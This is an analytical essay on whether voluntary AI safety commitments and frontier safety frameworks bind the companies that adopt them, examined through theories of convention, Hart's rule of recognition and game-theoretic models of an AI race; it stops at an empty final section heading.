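# Do voluntary safety commitments bind the organisations that adopt them?

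## The commitments AI companies have made, and what being bound would mean

A voluntary safety commitment is a public statement, not required by law, that an organisation will do or refrain from doing certain things for the sake of safety. Since 2023, most large AI developers have made several. They have signed pledges that governments announced, and they have written their own documents about when a new model would be too dangerous to train or release. These are "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and the dangers are severe, such as a chatbot that could coach an amateur through making a biological weapon.

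People disagree about whether safety pledges put a developer under a duty. A company that departs from its own pledge might be wronging somebody, breaking the law, or merely changing its mind. The wording matters because companies have promised quite different things.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven American companies. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, sort them into four technology giants (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) and three AI laboratories (OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection). The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight items. The companies would:

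- have insiders and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming;
- work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop ways for users to tell when audio or images come from an AI;
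- publish reports on the abilities and limits of each significant new model;
- prioritise research on societal risks such as bias;
- build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

Breaches of some of these commitments are much easier to identify than breaches of others. A company that releases a significant new model and publishes no report on it has plainly failed to do what it said, but it is hard to say what would count as failing to "work toward" sharing information. Where an item in the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than the industry frontier of the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Eight more companies joined in September, when the White House, in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the commitments "an important bridge to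 government action". The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compares models with each company's own most advanced model. A company some way behind the leaders could therefore have a model that fell within scope in September but would not have done under the July wording.

In both texts, the companies "intend" the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This states an intention, although tying the end point to an outside event makes it look like a term in a promise. Someone who says she intends to stay in her job until spring has not promised to stay. No one is assigned to decide when new regulations cover substantially the same issues.

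The commitments have two larger gaps. First, Ee and O'Brien point out that the commitments don't explain how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. As worded, a company could test a model, find something alarming, report it and release the model anyway. Second, an Associated Press story from the day of the announcement, which ran as PBS News' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that some of the commitments call for third-party oversight without detailing who will do the auditing or hold the companies accountable.

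### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The first gap narrowed on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit that sixteen organisations had agreed to a new set of commitments. They included all seven of the July companies and developers from outside the United States such as Mistral AI, Naver and G42. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, reported in February 2025 that four more had joined: Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

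Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each organisation undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. In the framework, the organisation would set thresholds beyond which it would regard a risk as intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it had chosen them, and state what it would do if a model reached one. In the strongest sentence in either set of pledges, organisations "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

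Two features weaken that sentence somewhat. First, each organisation sets its own threshold, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". Second, the signatories' "approaches", as detailed in the numbered paragraphs, "may evolve in the future", provided that the organisations give their reasons in public updates. The promise not to develop or deploy is in one of those paragraphs, so, read literally, it may evolve too, and only the three broad outcomes at the head of the document (manage risks effectively, be accountable, be transparent) are fixed. The wording also allows a more generous reading, in which a company may change its methods but must still deliver the result.

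### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's own document stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Most of them centre on if-then commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained in a 2024 primer. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are.

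The primer works through an example that starts with a capability threshold, or tripwire. The model reaches it when it can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon, such as a biological weapon.

The developer then needs a test for that. The ideal test would be to give determined novices the model and some basic equipment, tell them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use stand-ins. They might have volunteers do similar laboratory work on something harmless. A far cheaper option is to ask the model biology questions, on the reasoning that a model that does badly could hardly replace an expert adviser. Because the cheap tests are easier than the real task, failing them is reassuring, but passing them does little to show that the model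 could help a novice make the weapon. One remedy is to leave a buffer by acting when a model seems to be nearing the threshold.

Under the safeguards in the example, the developer may offer the model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to extract the dangerous advice, and may keep the weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot manage this should not deploy or even store the model, which in practice probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

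Real frameworks are looser. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research group that evaluates AI models, quotes the second version of OpenAI's framework. Under that version, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk, so how much the commitment requires depends largely on what counts as sufficient.

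METR counted twelve developers that had published a framework by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve for *Silent Revision* and still counted twelve developers in September 2026. Of METR's twelve frameworks, nine contained capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. All twelve had provisions for updating the document.

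The other Seoul signatories had published less. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six as having published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

### Three questions about being bound

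Arguments over whether these documents are "binding" often conflate three questions: whether the developer had a duty to adopt the commitment, whether it has a duty to keep the commitment after adopting it, and whether it may withdraw or change it.

The word "voluntary" applies only to the first of these questions. Marriage is also voluntary, yet spouses have obligations to each other. Even the first question is less simple for the frameworks, because the twenty Seoul signatories had already said they would publish one. If Mistral had a duty to adopt a framework, the simplest explanation is that it had a duty to keep its Seoul pledge.

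If a developer that never signed anything is bound, it must be for another reason. The White House offered one in the preamble to the July text, where it wrote that companies have "a duty to make sure their products are safe" before releasing them to the public. Biden (2023), in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, likewise described the commitments as helping the industry fulfil its "fundamental obligation to Americans". Such a prior duty, if it exists, does not depend on the pledge, so a company that abandoned the pledge would still have it. But the duty would not necessarily require the eight items in particular, since a company might make its products safe by other means.

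A duty to keep a framework constrains a developer less the more freely the developer can change it. If a developer may rewrite its framework whenever it likes, it only has to follow the current text. Even then, it cannot ignore a threshold and amend the document afterwards.

Developers do rewrite their commitments. Anthropic's framework has gone through nine versions since September 2023, and version 3.0, in 2026, dropped a promise to pause training unilaterally. Meta once wrote that it would not release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. The second version of its framework calls for deploying such a model with mitigations, and Meta acknowledges the change in its change log. Zhu traced changes to individual commitments through twelve revisions at seven developers. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework.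 That percentage excludes 173 new commitments, so it does not show that the frameworks became laxer overall. The coding is also open to some doubt, since language models did much of it and no human coded independently of Zhu.

Zhu also asked whether a reader could learn of each change from the developer's own account of the revision. For 64% of the changes at developers that gave an account, the reader could not learn both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Even on a looser test, which required the account only to mention the kind of commitment concerned, 30% of the changes failed. These figures exclude xAI, which revised its framework four times (the first time from a draft) without any account that Zhu could find. xAI signed the Seoul commitments, which include a clause about giving public reasons for changes. If that clause binds, xAI broke it by not explaining its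 revisions, even if it was free to make them.

### Obligation, law and enforcement

An obligation, or duty, is a requirement that, if broken without excuse, justifies blame, a demand for performance or a legal remedy. Some obligations are only moral. If a man promises to drive a friend to the airport and then stays in bed, the friend has good reason to be angry but no legal claim. Other obligations are legal and may have little moral weight of their own. A driver must renew a car's registration by a certain date, for example, but few people would feel very guilty about being a day late.

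An obligation can exist without being enforceable. It is enforceable if some person or body has the legal power to compel performance or penalise breach. In English law, for example, a borrower still owes a debt that has become too old for the lender to sue over.

The Associated Press noted that nobody had the job of holding the companies to account. This is a point about enforceability, and it leaves open whether the companies were obliged to keep their commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's assessment of AI companies, contains a similar criticism, that the frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. The institute also found that the frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, which is a more basic defect. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it is hard to say what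 the developer has to do, even if someone enforces the commitment.

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI risk management is still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions are turning some practices into legal requirements. According to Zhu, the frameworks now have legal force in the European Union and California.

### Two readings of a framework

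On one reading, adopting a framework creates duties. By publishing its framework, Meta would have taken on a duty to somebody to hold back high-risk models. It would then have needed a justification, or the consent of whoever it owed that duty to, before loosening the rule.

On the other reading, a framework only defines which conduct counts as following it, just as the rules of chess define which moves are legal without obliging anyone to play. If a developer has a duty to follow its framework, that duty comes from another source, perhaps a prior duty not to endanger people, a contract or a statute.

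The pledges themselves offer support for both readings. "Commit not to develop or deploy" is the ordinary language of promising. The July 2023 preamble fits the second reading better, because in it the White House said the companies already had a duty to make safe products and called the pledge a first step toward later "binding obligations". On that account, the pledge is something like a description of careful conduct in the meantime.

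The readings lead to different conclusions when a developer's model is over its threshold, the safeguards are not ready and a competitor is about to release. Suppose the developer goes ahead and the model does no harm. On the first reading, the developer has still wronged whoever was entitled to its restraint. On the second, it has failed to comply with its own document, which was wrong only if some other rule required it to comply.

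## Conventions that solve a coordination problem

Someone who drives on the left in the United States does wrong, even though she never promised to keep right. It would be wrong even if no traffic law applied, because everyone else keeps right and she might kill someone. If safety frameworks work the same way, they could bind a developer that has signed nothing. The comparison holds only if AI developers face the same kind of problem as drivers and already have a duty to solve it.

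### Lewis's theory of convention

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of such rules in *Convention* (1969). He began with coordination problems, in which people want to match their actions and could do so in more than one way. For example, two friends who want to have dinner together and like two restaurants equally need to choose the same one. When the same problem keeps coming up, people may settle on one solution, and nobody then gains by departing from it.

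The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces Lewis's full definition. A regularity in how a group behaves in a recurrent situation is a convention if:

1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do;
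5. everyone would prefer universal conformity to some other, incompatible regularity, provided that at least all but one conformed to that one.

All this must also be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *Conventions and Status Functions*, a 2022 paper on what makes a practice conventional, illustrates the requirement with a book club whose members all arrive at eight. Suppose each member believes that the others come at eight out of blind habit. They are perfectly coordinated, but Lewis would not call their practice a convention, because each thinks she is only taking advantage of what the others would do anyway. Lewis later relaxed his definition to allow occasional exceptions.

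The fourth condition matters most for AI. A driver who keeps right also wants every other driver to keep right. In many other kinds of cooperation, people want others to follow the rule but would rather break it themselves.

The legal philosopher Andrei Marmor accepts Lewis's theory for coordination problems but thinks it leaves out other kinds of convention. He gives a more general definition, which Giudice, in *Social Conventions*, a review of Marmor's 2009 book of that name, quotes in full. It has three conditions:

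- a group of people normally follows a rule, R, in certain circumstances;
- they have a reason, A, to follow it;
- there is at least one other rule, S, such that if they had actually been following S, A would have been reason enough to follow S instead, at least partly because S was the rule people generally followed.

It must also be impossible, or pointless, to follow R and S together. In the driving case, R is the rule of keeping right, A is the wish to avoid collisions and S is the rule of keeping left. If Americans had always kept left, the wish to avoid collisions would now be a reason to keep left. A convention is arbitrary in the sense that people's good reason for following it would have supported another rule equally well.

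*On convention* (Marmor, 1996) distinguishes coordination conventions from others by whether one can describe the problem, and what people want, before mentioning the convention. Drivers wanted to avoid collisions before they had a rule about which side to drive on, whereas the problems chess players face did not exist before chess. AI developers were already competing to build potentially dangerous models before they had safety frameworks, so they had a prior problem too, although it may not have been a coordination problem.

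### How the idea entered legal philosophy

Legal philosophers took up Lewis's theory because it seemed to solve a puzzle about law. Law seems to rest on social facts, such as what legislatures enact and what judges do, yet it is presented as setting out what people ought to do. A coordination convention has both features, because it is a pattern in people's behaviour that gives each of them a reason to join in.

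The best-known attempt to use Lewis's idea is Postema's *Coordination and Convention at the Foundations of Law* (1982). Postema applied it to the rule of recognition, the practice by which judges identify what counts as law, as Valadares Filho explains in *O convencionalismo jurídico no raciocínio prático social* (2022), a dissertation on Postema's work. H. L. A. Hart, who had introduced that rule, later drew on Lewis too. The idea also spread to social science, where Hadfield and Weingast's *What is Law?* (2011) modelled a legal order that relies entirely on decentralised enforcement. AI companies that have made pledges no authority enforces are in roughly that position.

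The main criticism is that people do not obey legal rules simply because others obey them, and Matczak (2022) accepts it in *Ruth G. Millikan's Conventionalism and Law*. A review in Jotwell, a journal about new legal scholarship, gives examples of other motives, such as that one judge may conform because of his oath of office and another because it is the best way to feed her family. Postema himself moved away from his first account. According to Valadares Filho, he came to think it relied too heavily on individual preferences and neglected the role of public argument in law.

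The same doubt applies to frameworks. One company may publish a framework because large customers ask for it, and another because its founders fear what they are building. If neither cares whether the other has one, the two documents may look alike without any convention between the companies.

### From a convention to a duty

Suppose that people do follow a coordination convention. The argument that it obliges them appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* (2001), an entry that Marmor wrote: such a convention is obligatory if people already have an obligation to solve the problem that gave rise to it. For the side of the road, it goes like this:

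1. Drivers have a duty not to endanger other people.
2. They cannot fulfil it on a two-way road unless they all keep to the same side.
3. In the United States, people keep right.
4. So drivers in the United States have a duty to keep right.

The duty comes from the first step, and the convention supplies only the third, which settles what the duty requires. When the same driver flies to London, the same duty requires keeping left. If enough American drivers switched sides, keeping right would become dangerous, and the duty would require keeping left there too.

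The argument does not apply where nobody had a duty to solve the coordination problem. Musicians who swap recordings, for example, have good reason to use a common file format, but one who saves hers in an obscure format mostly inconveniences herself.

Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms even without a prior duty. Someone who conforms does what others expect and want, and what serves his own preferences. Lewis argued that, other things being equal, people ought to do what satisfies both their own preferences and other people's. Those who see someone break the convention will also tend to reproach or distrust him. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that this shows only that conventions tend to become norms, since a group could follow a Lewis convention without anyone regarding it as a norm or punishing a breach.

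Lewis's argument has another weakness when applied to competing companies. It assumes that those who conform benefit from doing so, so it gives no reason for restraint to a developer that would profit from breaking the convention.

### Three games between developers

Game theory offers a way to test how far developers resemble drivers. In the example below, two AI companies each choose between two actions without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers are invented, and a higher number is better for the company.

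In the first game, the companies choose between two formats for reporting their safety tests. If the formats match, outsiders can compare the results, and each company gets 2. If they don't, each gets 0. Both using format A is stable, and so is both using format B. This is a coordination problem, like choosing which side of the road to drive on. Once the companies have settled on a format, nobody has to threaten them to keep them using it. Marmor (1998) notes in *Legal Conventionalism* that solving a coordination problem does not call for sanctions. In practice, each company would probably prefer its own format, which would make the choice harder. But as long as both would rather match than not, neither would want to leave the common format afterwards.

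In the other two games, each company chooses to be either careful or fast. A careful company holds a model back until it has tested the model and the safeguards are ready.

| Game | Both careful | One careful, one fast | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4 each | careful 0, fast 3 | 2 each |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | careful 0, fast 4 | 1 each |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a penalty of 2 for going fast | 3 each | careful 0, fast 2 | −1 each |

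The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all work together, though any of them can catch a hare alone. In this game, both companies do best if both are careful. If a company believes its rival will be careful with probability *p*, being careful has an average payoff of 4*p*, and going fast has an average payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Being careful is better only if *p* is above 2/3. So a company that gives its rival a 60% chance of being careful will go fast, even though it would prefer that both be careful. A believable pledge could help by raising *p*.

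Strictly speaking, neither stable outcome in the stag hunt is a Lewis convention. Going fast fails the fourth condition because a company that goes fast would rather its rival were careful, which would give it 3 instead of 2. Being careful fails the fifth because it has no alternative that could be a convention. The philosopher Seumas Miller used the original stag hunt to argue that Lewis's definition is too strict, since hunting stag together seems to be a convention. Even if he is right, going fast is not an alternative to being careful in the way that keeping left is an alternative to keeping right. Keeping left prevents collisions as well as keeping right does, but going fast is not another way for the two companies to be safe.

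In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by going fast whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival is fast. Both companies therefore go fast and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both were careful. Reassurance doesn't help, because a company gains by going fast even when it is certain its rival will be careful. A penalty for going fast changes the outcome if it is larger than the gain of 1. With a penalty of 2, as in the last row of the table, being careful is always better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on law says that law's main role in such situations is to supply this kind of coercion.

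Retaliation can sometimes serve as a penalty. The economist Robert Sugden argues that people who face the same dilemma repeatedly may settle into a convention of cooperating with those who cooperate and punishing those who don't. But retaliation deters only those who care about later rounds, and a company that expects the winner of the current race to dominate the market might not care much.

### Which parts of a framework resemble which game

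The reporting game fits the parts of a framework that help outsiders understand and compare companies, such as the names of risk levels, the layout of test results and the channels for passing on warnings. If a company has a duty to report its risks, and other companies have settled on a way of reporting theirs, it probably has a duty to do the same. The duty is modest, and a company with a good reason to use another format could use it and explain why.

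So far, however, companies have hardly any common standard to follow. Each sets its own thresholds, if it sets any. At most, the practice of publishing some sort of framework meets Marmor's first condition, but no particular rule about when to stop does.

Some precautions fit none of the three games. A company has a commercial reason to stop thieves from copying its model weights, whatever its competitors do. It may still spend less on security than the public would want, because some of the harm from a theft would fall on other people.

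The commitment to hold back a dangerous model is the most important part of a framework and the hardest to classify. A company faces a stag hunt if it does better when everyone is careful than when it alone rushes, and a prisoner's dilemma if it does best by rushing alone. Which one it faces depends on how much it gains by being first and how much it would suffer if something went wrong. Companies' behaviour doesn't settle the question, because the same decision can fit both. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause unilaterally would make sense in a prisoner's dilemma, and also in a stag hunt in which Anthropic doubted that its rivals would pause.

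In a stag hunt, a company that has a duty to make the race safe, and good reason to think its rivals are being careful, has little excuse for rushing. If it doubts them, the duty might instead require it to help build confidence, for example by letting outsiders check its own restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rivals' restraint makes rushing more profitable, so their compliance with the rule cannot by itself oblige a company to comply. Any duty to be careful must come from elsewhere, such as a promise, a statute or a prior duty not to harm people.

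### A model of pledges in an AI race

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied how pledges might work in such a race. In their model, two developers compete over an average of 100 rounds, and each either takes precautions throughout or never does. Precautions cost money and slow a developer down. In the main example, an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. Both earn a little along the way, and the winner takes a prize of 10,000, or they split it if they tie. But an unsafe developer may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

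If unsafe developers move *s* times as fast as safe ones, developers as a group do better by being unsafe when the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/*s*, or about 33% in the example. Above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 78%, safe conduct wins out without intervention. Between these thresholds, the group would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe conduct spreads.

Working through the paper's numbers produces both careful-or-fast games within this middle zone. With a 50% chance of disaster, two safe developers average 51 a round each and two unsafe ones average 38.5. An unsafe developer facing a safe one averages 76.2 while its rival averages 0.6, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 70% chance, the lone unsafe developer averages only 45.7, less than the 51 it would get if both were safe, and two unsafe ones average 23.1 each, so the race becomes a stag hunt.

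Han and colleagues then let developers commit to being safe before the race starts. A commitment takes effect only if both sides agree, and only a developer that commits and then cuts corners can be punished, by being slowed down. Either the rival imposes the punishment, which slows the rival down too, or an outside institution does. Developers can stay out and be safe or unsafe, commit and cheat, or commit honestly. Those that commit honestly go fast if the other side refuses to commit, and some of them also punish cheats.

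The researchers calculated which strategies would last in a population of 100 developers that tended to copy those who did better and occasionally tried something new. At low risk, most ended up acting unsafely and making no commitment. In the lower part of the middle zone, developers that committed and punished cheats took over. At higher risks, most acted safely without committing.

The researchers compared this with punishing all unsafe conduct, whether or not the developer had committed. When punishing slowed the punisher only a little and the developer being punished a lot, punishing everyone suppressed risk-taking even where the group would have gained from it. When punishing slowed both equally, much unsafe conduct remained in the middle zone, and voluntary commitments reduced it. Punishment by an institution gave similar results, although weaker penalties made the middle zone less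 safe.

The prisoner's dilemma in the table shows why commitments of this kind can work. Suppose a pledge takes effect only if both companies sign it, and a company that then breaks it loses 2 as a penalty. If the other company is willing to sign, a company gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing. If the other refuses, signing makes no difference. Each company therefore has a reason to sign, even though it might later face the penalty itself.

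AI companies' actual pledges lack most of the model's features. The Seoul commitment to hold back an AI system above the threshold does not depend on what competitors do, and it carries no penalty. Breaches are obvious in the model, whereas outsiders may be unable to tell whether a real company has reduced a risk enough. Because the model's commitments carry a penalty from the start, it cannot show that a pledge without one would change anyone's behaviour, let alone create a duty. Even in the model, some developers made commitments and then cheated when punishment was inefficient.

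The model also leaves out everyone except the developers. It assumes that a disaster wipes out the developer's winnings but harms no one else, so "collectively preferred" means preferred by the developers. If an AI system helped someone release a pathogen, most of the victims would not be developers. Counting the harm to them would shrink the range in which unsafe development is the better choice, possibly by a lot.

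### Do developers have a prior duty?

The argument for a prior duty starts from the premise that developers, like the drivers, create a danger. They therefore have a duty, like the one the White House invoked in 2023, not to impose that danger on other people. If competition makes it hard for any one company to be careful, the companies ought to address the competition together, for example by agreeing on common tests or making their restraint visible to one another.

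One can accept the duty not to endanger people but deny that it is a duty to solve a coordination problem. A driver can be safe only if she keeps to the same side of the road as everyone else. A developer can decline to release a dangerous model whatever its competitors do, although it may lose a lot of money. Its duty then resembles the duty not to torture, which, as Giudice explains, Marmor treats as independent of whether other people comply. On this view, each company owes the public its own restraint, and governments, which can impose penalties, should deal with the race.

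A defender of the wider duty could reply that one company's restraint may achieve little if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later. That is true, but the reply relies on a duty to stop others from causing harm, which is harder to establish than a duty not to cause it oneself. It is also hard to know how dangerous a model is. Han and colleagues point out that the risk of a new technology may become clear only after it is in wide use. This uncertainty does not excuse a company from testing its models, but it means people can honestly disagree about when to stop.

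The objection seems right about the decision to hold back a dangerous model, because if releasing the model would be wrong, it would be wrong with or without a convention. The argument from convention is more persuasive for common tests and reports, because no company acting alone can make its results comparable with everyone else's. Suppose developers owe the public a usable account of the risks they impose, and most report biological risks in the same way. A newcomer that reported them differently for no good reason would then be failing in that duty, even if it had never signed a pledge.

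## Conventions that define a practice

Marmor calls the rules of chess constitutive conventions because they create the activity they govern. Unlike the rule of keeping right, they did not solve a problem that people already had. He argues, as part of a dispute about judges, that such rules cannot give anyone a duty to take up the activity. If safety frameworks are like chess, a developer breaks no rule by never writing one.

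### Hart's rule of recognition

A parking restriction is law in England because a council imposed it under powers granted by an Act of Parliament. It is harder to say what makes Acts of Parliament law. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart answered that every legal system rests on a rule of recognition, which officials use to identify which other rules are laws. The rule specifies some feature that officials take, in Hart's words quoted in *In Defense of Hart*, as "a conclusive affirmative indication" that another rule belongs to the system.

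The rule of recognition exists because officials follow it and accept it as a standard for judging their own decisions and their colleagues', not because a higher law makes it valid. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view. Earlier theorists had described law as commands backed by threats, which makes it hard to distinguish a tax collector's demand from a robber's. Hart objected that people who accept a legal system think breaking the law justifies a penalty, as well as making one likely.

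In a postscript to the second edition of *The Concept of Law*, Hart wrote that the rule of recognition rests on "a conventional form of judicial custom". He added that an English judge treats Parliament's legislation as supreme partly because other judges do so and their predecessors did (quoted in Dyrda, *The Banality of Law*, 2012).

In *The Concept of Law Revisited*, a review of the second edition, the legal philosopher Leslie Green (1996) objected that "mere conventions" sit "uneasily with any notion of obligation". If all the judges in a court wear black shoes, a judge who wears brown ones has done nothing wrong. But if she ignored an Act of Parliament, lawyers would accuse her of breaching her duty, and it is not obvious how a shared habit could create that duty.

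One answer is that judges have a coordination problem, since the law would be chaotic if each applied different statutes. Marmor agrees but thinks solving it cannot be the main purpose of the rule of recognition. As Dyrda explains, Marmor's point is that people cannot coordinate as judges until some set of rules has made them judges.

### Rules that create an activity

The philosopher John Searle distinguished regulative rules, which govern something people could do anyway, from constitutive rules, which make a new activity possible. A rule about which side of the road to drive on is regulative, since people could drive without it, whereas the rules of chess are constitutive, since without them people could push pieces around a board but could not castle or win.

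Marmor adapts this distinction. In his version, according to Dyrda, a set of connected rules creates a practice, rather than a single rule creating a single action. The rules also regulate what people do within the practice. For example, the rule about bishops helps make chess the game it is and also determines where a player may move her bishop.

Marmor thinks that wanting to play an intellectual board game, and having to agree on its rules, is too vague a coordination problem to explain chess, since countless other games would have solved it. A wish to play chess in particular could not have come before the game either. As Marmor points out in a note to *Legal Conventionalism*, a person may have no reason at all to play chess unless the game exists. Players do have to coordinate once it exists, for example by agreeing on who has the white pieces, but few would give the need to coordinate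 as their reason for playing.

Marmor also describes some typical differences between the two kinds of convention, which Dyrda summarises. A coordination convention can stand alone, as keeping right does, whereas constitutive conventions come in systems. A coordination convention fails if most people do not know what it is, but people can live with a constitutive one while leaving the details to experts, just as most people who obey the law could not explain exactly how a bill becomes law. Once a coordination convention works well, there is no pressure to change it, while constitutive conventions keep changing, partly because the people involved argue about what makes the practice valuable.

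### From the rules to a duty

Marmor's argument about duty has four steps:

1. The rules of a practice say what counts as taking part in it.
2. They leave open whether anyone should take part.
3. The practice may create values of its own, but these appeal only to people who care about them.
4. So if someone has a duty to take part, that duty comes from outside the practice.

The rules of chess do not tell anyone to play chess. If a chess federation added a rule that everyone must play, that rule would bind only people who already had some reason to obey the federation.

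The third step responds to the objection that a practice may be so good that people ought to join it. Chess has its own standards of excellence, and players admire a clever sacrifice that would mean nothing outside the game. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says such values are "only there for those who care to see them", so someone who finds chess tedious is not making a mistake.

This seems less plausible for a practice like medicine, because a person who saw no value in relieving pain would be missing something. Marmor could answer that relieving pain was valuable before there were doctors, so medicine serves that value without having created it. That seems right, but then the third step applies only to values that a practice creates, and safety is not one of them.

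The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a soccer referee to distinguish two kinds of duty. A referee must award a penalty kick when the rules require one, even if she thinks penalty kicks are a silly way to decide a match. She has this duty within the practice because she is refereeing. The rules of soccer do not give her a duty to join the practice by becoming a referee. If she promised the league that she would turn up on Saturday, she may have a duty to do so, but that duty comes from her promise.

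Marmor answers Green that a judge is in the same position. As long as she acts as a judge, the rule of recognition determines which sources of law she should apply. Whether she should serve that legal system at all is a moral question, and under a vicious enough government the answer might be no. In *Philosophy of Law*, a reply to critics of his book of the same name, Marmor (2014) writes that if someone has good reasons to play, the rules determine how to go about it.

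In *The Normativity of Law*, Green imagines joining a game just to annoy the other players and asks whether he would be morally bound to play by the rules. The rules specify how he should move, but he objects that Marmor does not explain where a moral duty to move that way would come from. If the annoying player wrongs the others, it is probably because he let them think he would play properly, which would be wrong in any game. So a duty within a practice is only what the rules require of a participant, who may still need a further reason to care about the rules.

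### Reasons to take part

In the 2011 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on law, Marmor concludes that "Constitutive conventions, by themselves, cannot ground an obligation to engage in the practice". The 2025 revision softens this, saying that the values of a practice may give people reasons to take part in it or support it, at least if they have the relevant interests.

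The two versions are compatible, because people can have a reason to do something without having a duty to do it. A good film gives people who like films a reason to see it, but they wrong nobody by staying at home. The 2025 text still holds that any duty to take part in a legal system would have to come from broader considerations outside the practice.

It does, however, take more seriously the possibility that a practice could be valuable in a way that matters to everyone. Some philosophers think this is true of legal systems whose rules are public, consistent and not retroactive, because such rules let people know where they stand, whatever the laws say. But a government can publish clear rules, follow them scrupulously and still use them to oppress people, so it is hard to derive a general duty to support a legal system from the orderliness of its rules.

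Similarly, a company that publishes the thresholds in its safety framework and keeps to them makes its conduct easier to predict and criticise. Anyone who values this has a reason to want more companies to do it. But a company could also publish and keep to thresholds that are recklessly high.

Philosophers dispute even the modest idea of a duty within a practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some think that a person who says a judge must apply a statute is only expressing their own acceptance of the legal system, or is engaged in a kind of pretence. Others hold that a legal duty is a moral duty that exists because of what legislatures and courts have done. On this view, the distinction between duties within a practice and moral duties would not hold for law, though it could still hold for soccer.

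### Is chess really different from driving?

Giudice argues that Marmor's contrast between chess and driving is unfair because it compares a whole game with a single rule. Marmor asks why someone plays chess and why someone drives on the right. When single rules are compared, the two practices look alike. A player moves her rook in straight lines because her opponent expects it, much as a driver keeps right because other drivers do. The practices also look alike when compared as whole systems, since coordination isn't the purpose of either. People accept a system of traffic law to avoid harm, and they play chess because they enjoy it.

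Giudice suggests that the two ideas may apply at different levels, so that particular rules coordinate behaviour while whole practices are constitutive. Chess fits this suggestion. Ludwig (2020), in *The Social Construction of Legal Norms*, points out that its rules do not specify which physical objects are the pawns. Two people can play with bottle caps on a checked tablecloth, but first they have to agree which cap is which piece. Even a constitutive rule can therefore leave its users with a coordination problem.

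The objection weakens Marmor's claim that there are two kinds of rule more than it weakens his conclusion about duties. On Giudice's account, someone could still ask whether she ought to take part in a practice as a whole. The harm that traffic law prevents suggests a duty to take part in it, whereas nothing suggests a duty to play chess. The important difference is whether people already had a duty to achieve what the practice helps them achieve.

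Postema thought that Marmor did not need a second kind of convention and could broaden the notion of coordination instead, for which Postema came to prefer the word "cooperation". Marmor replied in 2019 that countless practices did not begin as solutions to any earlier problem, and that insisting otherwise belittles human inventiveness, since people also invent practices because they find them worth doing. This reply is convincing for chess and opera, but less so for safety frameworks, which companies wrote because they or other people were worried about their models.

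### Whether "convention" is the right word

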